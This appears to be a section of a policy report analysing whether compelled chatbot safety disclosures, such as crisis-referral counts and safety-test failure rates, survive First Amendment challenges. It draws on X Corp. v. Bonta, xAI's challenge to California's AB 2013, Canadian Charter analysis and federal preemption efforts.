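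Exemptions for work or study tools should depend on what the product can do and who uses it, because a company can easily describe a general chatbot that way. Teenagers may use a homework helper to talk about suicide if it will answer them. A company that seeks an exemption could use a random sample of conversations to show that users almost never raise such subjects and that its chatbot responds safely when they do.

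## Whether governments may compel these reports

California, Oregon and Washington will soon require chatbot operators to disclose how many crisis referrals they issue. An American company can ask a court to block such a law by arguing that it forces the company to speak. X, Elon Musk's social media company, used this argument to defeat part of a California reporting law, and Musk's AI company is now using it against another.

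### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people. It limits the government's power to make someone speak as well as its power to silence them, and a report that a company has to write counts as speech. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), judges can apply any of three tests to a reporting law:

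| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Laws rarely pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny | To commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | To commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass |

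Until recently, courts usually applied a lenient test to factual disclosures required of businesses. The test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion is a controversial subject.

Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about cell phone radiation. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

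### X's victory over California

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general every six months. A company that left out required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction against the parts of the report that concerned six subjects: hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and the distribution of controlled substances. For these subjects, a company had to report:

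- whether its terms of service defined them, and how
- its policies on them
- how many posts it had flagged and acted on, how many views those posts had received, and how many users had appealed and won

Judge Smith, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), concluded that such a report reveals a company's opinions on political disputes, such as whether a post with slogans from campus protests is hate speech. The reports weren't advertisements, and companies had no economic reason to write them, so Smith held that they probably weren't commercial speech. California replied that it only wanted transparency about a product. Smith answered that a state could say the same about making a company disclose its managers' political affiliations, which might also interest customers.

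The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. Smith suggested that the state could have asked companies whether they moderated a subject without asking them to define it, or required them to publish a sample of removed posts. But in a footnote he declined to say whether either would be constitutional. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* on Eric Goldman's blog (2024) objects that options that may be unconstitutional aren't really alternatives.

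The decision is a warning for anyone designing a transparency report, because the court blocked the requirement to report counts as well as the requirement to report definitions. A count such as "We removed 12,000 posts for misinformation" depends on what the company considers misinformation. The court left open whether California could still require the more general parts of the report, such as the terms of service and an explanation of how companies respond to user complaints.

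X and California later settled. Engadget's *X sues New York over hate speech disclosure law* describes X as having "ultimately prevailed".

### Rulings in other states

Federal appeals courts had earlier applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to disclosure requirements in Texas and Florida and allowed most of them. Texas required platforms to explain how they moderate content and to publish high-level statistics, while Florida required them to disclose their standards and rule changes. Smith distinguished these laws from AB 587 because neither singled out controversial subjects. The Supreme Court set aside both appeals decisions in 2024 for other reasons, so they now offer weaker support for a reporting law.

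New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act is much closer to the part of AB 587 that failed. It requires social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content. X sued, but Manhattan federal judge John Cronan dismissed the case on August 26, 2026. According to Stempel (2026), Cronan rejected X's argument that the law violated the First Amendment by threatening it with lawsuits and fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech". The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind judges in New York, so similar laws can survive in one state and fail in another until the Supreme Court settles the question.

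New York also has an older Hateful Conduct Law, which requires social media companies to have a policy on hateful posts. A federal appeals court asked the state's highest court what the law requires, and in June 2026 the state court answered that companies don't have to adopt the state's definition of "hateful conduct" (Bloomberg Law, *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle*, 2026). Mann and Polster (2026), in *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law*, expect that answer to save the law. A state that wants reports from chatbot companies would therefore be wise to let them state their own policies rather than make them apply its definitions.

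### The case against chatbot reporting laws

A chatbot company could adapt X's argument as follows:

1. The categories in the report, such as "harmful" content, are contested.
2. A company that reports on a contested category has to express an opinion about it.
3. The report is therefore not ordinary commercial speech, and the law must pass strict scrutiny.

The strength of this argument depends on what the law requires a company to disclose, such as a count of crisis referrals, a failure rate from safety tests, or its definition of "harmful" content.

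#### Are the categories contested?

People disagree for moral and political reasons about what is "harmful", including whether a chatbot should explain contraception to a 14-year-old or tell drug users how to reduce their risks. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their products pose to children. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the judges objected that businesses had to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. California would have kept those reports confidential, so sending reports only to a regulator might not avoid this objection.

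Crisis referrals are much less contested. Clinicians argue about when a chatbot should show a hotline number, but whether it showed one is a recorded fact.

Test failure rates are harder to classify, because clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is good. A company could cite the glyphosate cases to argue that this disagreement makes any failure rate controversial. But clinicians probably disagree far less about whether a chatbot should give a suicidal teenager instructions for an overdose. A law that covers only such clear failures would be easier to defend than one that covers every reply a clinician might dislike.

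#### Does the figure express an opinion?

An operator can count its crisis referrals without deciding which users were really suicidal. California's SB 243 requires operators to issue these referral notices anyway, so the count only records how often they did. The notices may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In the pregnancy center case, the Supreme Court also objected that the clinics had to tell clients about services someone else provided, and a hotline notice also refers users to someone else's service.

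A company that reports a failure rate against its own published standard, such as four of 300 replies, is stating a fact about its own test. If the state writes the standard, the company has to judge its product by the state's idea of a good reply. Legislators could reduce this problem by asking about features that anyone can check, such as how many replies named a suicide method.

A definition of "harmful" is plainly an opinion. The state could argue that the company only has to repeat a definition it has already published, but Smith rejected a similar defense of AB 587 because a company's political beliefs don't become commercial speech just because they are in its moderation policy.

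A company would have better grounds to object to the requirement in California's SB 243 that operators describe how they "prohibit" replies about suicidal thoughts, because that wording implies a position on whether chatbots should discuss the subject. If the company won, the requirement to report referral counts would probably survive, because under SB 243 the other provisions remain valid if a court strikes one down.

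#### Does strict scrutiny follow?

A figure that involves some judgment may still be commercial speech. A parent choosing a chatbot can use its failure rate much as a car buyer uses a crash test result. Smith's example of the managers' politics shows that usefulness to customers alone isn't enough to make a disclosure commercial speech, but a failure rate also directly describes how the product works.

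If a court did apply strict scrutiny, a state would have a better case than California had with AB 587. That law's stated purpose was to help people choose where to get and share news and information, whereas a crisis report could help prevent deaths. The less restrictive alternatives, such as publishing a sample of real cases, would also be worse. For a chatbot, those cases would be users' private conversations, so publishing totals protects users better.

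### When the company's own product wrote the text

AB 587 concerned a platform's judgments about what other people may say. A chatbot's reply comes from the company's own product, so a report on bad replies is more like a report on product defects. A company can disclose that its chatbot gave overdose instructions in 2% of tests without taking a side on what citizens may post.

But a company could also use its authorship as a defense. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, not conduct. If so, making a company count its chatbot's "harmful" replies resembles making a newspaper count its harmful articles, which courts would almost certainly forbid.

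Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed a mother to continue suing Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Other courts don't have to follow this early trial-court ruling. The question has come up again in a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, also says courts should hold the companies accountable.

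These lawsuits are about whether a company has to pay for harm its chatbot caused. A reporting duty doesn't punish or change any reply, so a company could be found not liable and still have to report. Similarly, a publicly traded publisher must disclose its revenue even though its books have full First Amendment protection. The same reasoning would support a duty to count crisis referrals. It would give little support to a duty to count "harmful" replies, because the company would have to judge the content of its own speech.

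### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

The Ninth Circuit is now considering a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI to block California's AB 2013. The law requires AI developers to post high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law in March 2026. Bernal found that the summaries it requires help people decide which model to use and so are probably commercial speech, according to a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. The judge applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* standard because the law has little to do with misleading advertisements. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations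 and hypotheticals". But Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had presented more evidence.

Bernal's reasoning favors chatbot transparency reports, since a failure rate tells users at least as much about a product as its training data does. xAI's objections are also weaker against such reports:

- xAI argues that "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient reason to compel speech, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. Preventing suicides is a much stronger reason.
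- xAI fears that even a partial list of data sources would help its rivals. A rival could learn very little from a total number of crisis referrals.
- At a hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). SB 243 is easier to defend on this point, because its reports may contain only the listed items.

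The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remained in force. A decision could affect many other laws, because xAI wants courts to use *Zauderer* only for disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, only for speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that such a limit would call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California and argues that companies now control nearly all information about how their systems work.

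California, Oregon and Washington are all in the Ninth Circuit, so unless the judges decide the case on narrow grounds, their reasoning will guide any challenge to the three states' requirements to report referral counts.

### Canada's approach

The Canadian government can compel speech more easily if it has a good reason. Its justice minister must publish a statement on how each government bill affects rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The statement on the online safety bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression among the main rights affected. Canadian courts interpret that freedom to cover almost anything that conveys meaning, except violence or threats, so a duty to publish a digital safety plan probably limits it.

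But the Charter allows reasonable limits that the government can demonstrably justify in a free and democratic society. Canadian judges ask whether the goal is important, whether the law serves it, whether the law limits the right as little as reasonably possible, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm. An operator could still argue that "harmful content" is a contested category. That argument may trigger a test that laws rarely pass in the United States, but Canadian judges would treat it as one consideration among several.

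The statement also mentions the right against unreasonable searches, which could limit how many records the new regulator may demand. The statement is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional, and a court could disagree with the minister.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override a state reporting duty even if the duty is constitutional. X also argued that Congress had already done this with Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The trial judge disagreed because AB 587 penalized companies for failing to report, not for how they moderated posts. The Ninth Circuit did not decide the question. Section 230 would probably help a chatbot company even less, because the company's own system generates the replies.

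In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, including any that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Commerce Department has to refer the law to the Justice Department, which has to sue and persuade a judge to block it, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The list was due in March 2026. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in late April, and the list had still not been released when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote about that move in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

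The order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It also asked officials to propose a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them to exempt child safety protections. That exemption might protect California's audits for chatbots that children use, but it less clearly covers a referral count that includes users of all ages.

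Members of Congress have proposed going further. A bipartisan House plan from June would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed either. If Congress passed a three-year override covering chatbot reports in spring 2027, California might not receive its first referral counts until 2030. States have kept passing AI laws, ABC News reported in June (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

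### Which disclosures are safest

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product rather than make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. The ratings below apply that advice and the court decisions to chatbots. They are predictions, because most of those decisions concern other products.

| Disclosure | Legal risk in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
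| The company's crisis policy and any changes to it | Low | The company describes what it already does |
| Number of crisis referrals, police referrals and CSAM reports | Low | These are the company's own actions, and criminal law defines CSAM |
| Failure rate on the company's own tests, by its own standard | Low to medium | It is a fact about the product, but courts may be wary of making a company criticize what it sells |
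| Failure rate by a standard the state wrote | Medium | The company has to apply the state's view of a good reply |
| Assessment of how "harmful" the chatbot is to children | High | The Ninth Circuit has blocked a similar duty |
| Definitions of hate speech or misinformation, and counts based on them | High in the Ninth Circuit, lower in New York | Courts have disagreed about nearly identical duties |

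The failure rate that is legally safest to require is therefore one that readers can't compare between companies. A government can avoid this problem by having a regulator or university run the same test on every chatbot and publish the results. This doesn't compel speech, because the companies don't have to say anything.

Only the company can supply a failure rate for real conversations. To get it, a state could define a narrow event that takes little judgment to identify, such as a reply that names a suicide method after the user states an intent to die. The company would then report how many conversations included such a statement and in how many of those the chatbot named a method.
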